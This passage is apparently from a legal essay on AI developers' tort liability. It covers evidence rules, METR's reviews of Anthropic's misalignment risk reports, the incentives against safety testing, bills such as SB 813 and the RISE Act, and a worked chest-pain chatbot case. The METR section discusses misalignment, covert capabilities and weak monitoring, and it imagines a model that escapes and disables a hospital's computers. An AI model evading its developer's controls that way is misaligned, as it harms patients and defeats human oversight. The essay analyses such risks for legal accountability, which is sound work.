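California's rule against using later safety measures as evidence is narrower than the federal rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a manufacturer had started making a gearbox from stronger metal after an accident, and the state's supreme court let the plaintiff use the change to prove strict liability. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine's death. In state court, his parents may be able to use the controls to prove a design defect, but not negligence. A federal court would exclude that evidence on both claims unless an exception applied.

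### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside review can add the opinion of somebody who didn't build the model, which a developer's own file lacks. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The argument has eight numbered claims, much like a safety case. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

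On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

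A defendant with such a review would stress that it had asked for outside criticism and that the critics agreed with its conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions. A company trying to hide its problems would probably have behaved differently.

A plaintiff would reply that a model's weakness isn't evidence of its developer's care. A man who leaves a toy gun on a playground creates little danger, but that doesn't show he is careful with guns. The reassurance also disappears as models become more capable. Suppose a developer receives a review like this and a year later relies on the same methods to release a much more capable model, which escapes and disables a hospital's computers. The plaintiff could use the review to show that the developer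 knew its methods might miss the danger. The review would be much weaker evidence in a case about an injury before October 2026, because nobody had given the warning yet.

The review would be nearly useless to either side in a case like Winters's because it concerns catastrophes, not medical advice. A plaintiff would normally need testimony from an expert or one of the reviewers to prove that the review's criticisms were correct, and not just that the company had received them.

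The reviewers' access also matters. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company shared much more but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. A judge could order the company to show such material to a plaintiff's experts while keeping it from competitors, so a lawsuit may reveal more than a voluntary review.

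*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A jury should take this into account, but METR's reviews have been fairly critical. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

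### When test results become exhibits

Developers that look for faults in their own systems are the most likely to have all this evidence, but it can also be used against them. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests to show that it knew the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable, and a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. If Ford had never run those tests, the plaintiffs would have had less evidence to show the jury.

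Liability discourages a company from testing, investigating a bad result or telling anyone about it. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious defects of tort law as a way to govern AI. In other dangerous industries, regulators can counter this by demanding tests or reports. He argues that AI developers face much less of that pressure, although society depends on them to discover risks that hardly anyone else can study. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because proof that a company knew of a danger would still increase what it pays.

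Some invented figures show how the incentive works. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a chatbot has a fault that would cause $50 million of injuries. A $1 million test would reveal the fault, and a $5 million fix would halve the injuries. If the developer never tests, victims recover 40 per cent of their losses. If it tests, jurors treat the results as proof that it knew of the danger, and victims recover 80 per cent of the losses that remain.

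cost without the test = 20% × $50 million × 40% = $4 million

cost with the test = $1 million + 20% × ($5 million + $25 million × 80%) = $6 million

The test and fix would cost an expected $2 million and prevent an expected $5 million of injuries, so a careful developer would pay for them. A selfish developer would save the $2 million by staying ignorant, and would expect to save more if it feared punitive damages.

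Lawyers noticed the same problem with toxic chemicals. A person who blames a chemical for her cancer must first show that it can cause that cancer. She usually loses if nobody has done the studies, and often only the manufacturer has a reason to fund them. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) describes how this rule rewards companies that don't test. In *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), Margaret Berger explained why a corporation might rationally decide not to test or disclose. She proposed making companies liable for failing to investigate and disclose risks, without requiring victims to prove that the substance could cause their disease.

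Ignorance probably protects a chatbot's developer less than it protects a chemical company. The victim often has a transcript, and an expert can test a publicly available model in an afternoon, whereas a cancer study may take decades. The difference is smaller for a model whose weights are public, since attacks that use it are hard to trace. Developers also have other reasons to test, including their reputations and the consciences of their staff. Anthropic published 186 pages about its risks, many of which could help a plaintiff's lawyer. Ramakrishnan warns that the law shouldn't depend on such companies being more selfless than others.

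### Requiring the tests

Requiring testing is the most direct way to stop a developer from gaining an advantage by staying ignorant. Illinois has taken a step in this direction with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of the safety practices behind frontier models (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

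Auditing a company's practices is different from testing its model, and if a legislature lists particular tests, the list will soon be outdated. An AI regulator would also need the power to demand tests of models that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency often needed some evidence of a chemical's risk before it could order the tests that would provide such evidence. Congress didn't make those orders easier until 2016.

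Lawmakers could instead, as Ramakrishnan suggests, impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone and either made no reasonable effort to discover the harm or hadn't hired credible independent evaluators. In the example, if victims of an untested chatbot also recovered 80 per cent, skipping the test would cost the developer $8 million, and running it would save $2 million. Ramakrishnan doubts that penalties after the fact can fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant. He now wants independent bodies with legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt, though in 2024 he thought such regulation might be premature.

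### Rewarding verified developers

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a presumption of reasonable care in injury lawsuits for developers certified by state-approved private bodies. Fathom, a non-profit that supported the idea, promotes a similar system in which government sets safety goals and licensed verifiers compete to check whether developers meet them. SB 813 does not appear to have become law. California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, so its supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

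In the chatbot example, a presumption that cut recovery from 80 to 20 per cent would reduce the cost of testing to $3 million, less than the cost of ignorance. But a presumption might have a much smaller effect, because a negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. Presuming that the developer was careful changes little unless the law also demands stronger evidence to rebut it. The presumption would matter more where the plaintiff relies on an obvious malfunction, or in a California design case, where the developer normally has to justify its design.

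A safe harbour goes further and blocks some claims altogether. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their systems make while licensed professionals use them to serve clients. The developer would have to publish a description of the model and its design instructions, and explain its known limits to the professionals. Developers could still be sued for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. The bill does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

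The RISE Act wouldn't help OpenAI against Winters, who used the chatbot without a doctor. It might well block a claim by Ms Lee, whose doctor relied on software that missed her tumour. If the doctor had also been reasonably careful, nobody would compensate her. Publishing a model's known limits also gives its developer no reason to look for others.

Illinois's SB 3444 was broader still. It would have shielded developers of the most powerful models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion of property damage, if they had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill does not appear to have become law, and Illinois enacted the audit requirement instead. Publishing a report is a weak condition for so much protection, since a careless developer can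 do it. The bill would also have protected developers from liability for the disasters they already have too little incentive to prevent.

States have so far preferred requiring disclosure to granting immunity. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Texas's 2025 AI law gives companies a small incentive to test their systems, because a company that discovers its own violation through testing has a defence against the state's attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce that law, and injured people's ordinary claims are separate from it.

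### Who chooses the verifier

One objection to verification is that developers would pick lenient verifiers. Strict verifiers will lose clients to lenient ones, and the pressure to be lenient grows if a pass also brings legal protection. Supporters reply that the state could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. That would work for a verifier whose clients keep hurting people, but it would come too late to prevent a rare disaster.

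An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more truthful. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit. In the experiment, auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a common fund and checked by a second measurement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports that these auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and that the factories cut their pollution.

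A legislature could copy most of this for AI. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and many of their staff know people at the companies. Misalignment is also harder to measure than smoke, so a second check might produce an honest disagreement instead of exposing a false report. Until verification is more reliable, it makes more sense to let juries consider the results as evidence than to let the results decide cases.

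### Two developers and the same injury

Imagine two developers, Northgate and Calder, with similar general-purpose chatbots. In March 2027 each chatbot tells a woman with chest pain to wait until morning. Each woman is having a heart attack and suffers lasting damage that earlier treatment would have prevented. Both sue, and discovery produces two very different files:

| | Northgate | Calder |
|---|---|---|
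| Test | 5,000 simulated conversations about chest pain, graded by doctors | A multiple-choice medical exam, on which the model scored 95% |
| Result | 15 harmful replies, reduced to 5 by a new safeguard | No count of harmful replies |
| Release | A signed memo listing the 5 failures and answering one tester's objection | An email saying "we'll look at health after launch" |
| Framework | Promised health testing and did it | Promised "rigorous" health testing and has no record of any |
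| Outside review | A hospital team checked the grading | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Logs | Kept for a year, with a weekly sample checked | Deleted after 30 days |

Northgate's memo is the more alarming document because it proves that the company knew its chatbot would sometimes give this advice. Her lawyer will read all five replies aloud. But the memo also shows that Northgate looked for the problem, removed two thirds of it and had reasons for accepting the rest. Unless her expert can identify a further safeguard that was worth its cost, Northgate should win on negligence. It could still lose on product liability in a state where jurors ask only whether the chatbot was as safe as ordinary people expect.

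Calder will have trouble defending its conduct. Its exam didn't measure what the chatbot says to a frightened person, its certificate concerns procedures, and it broke its own promise. The woman it injured must still prove that the missing work would have helped her. Here she can use Northgate's results. A safeguard that removed two thirds of the harmful replies would have had about a 67 per cent chance of preventing hers. If there is an 80 per cent chance that she would have gone to hospital in time after better advice, the combined probability is:

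67% × 80% ≈ 53%

That is just enough, though Calder's lawyers would object that Northgate's chatbot is a different system and that the safeguard might have worked less well on Calder's. They would have a better argument if Calder had run the test itself.
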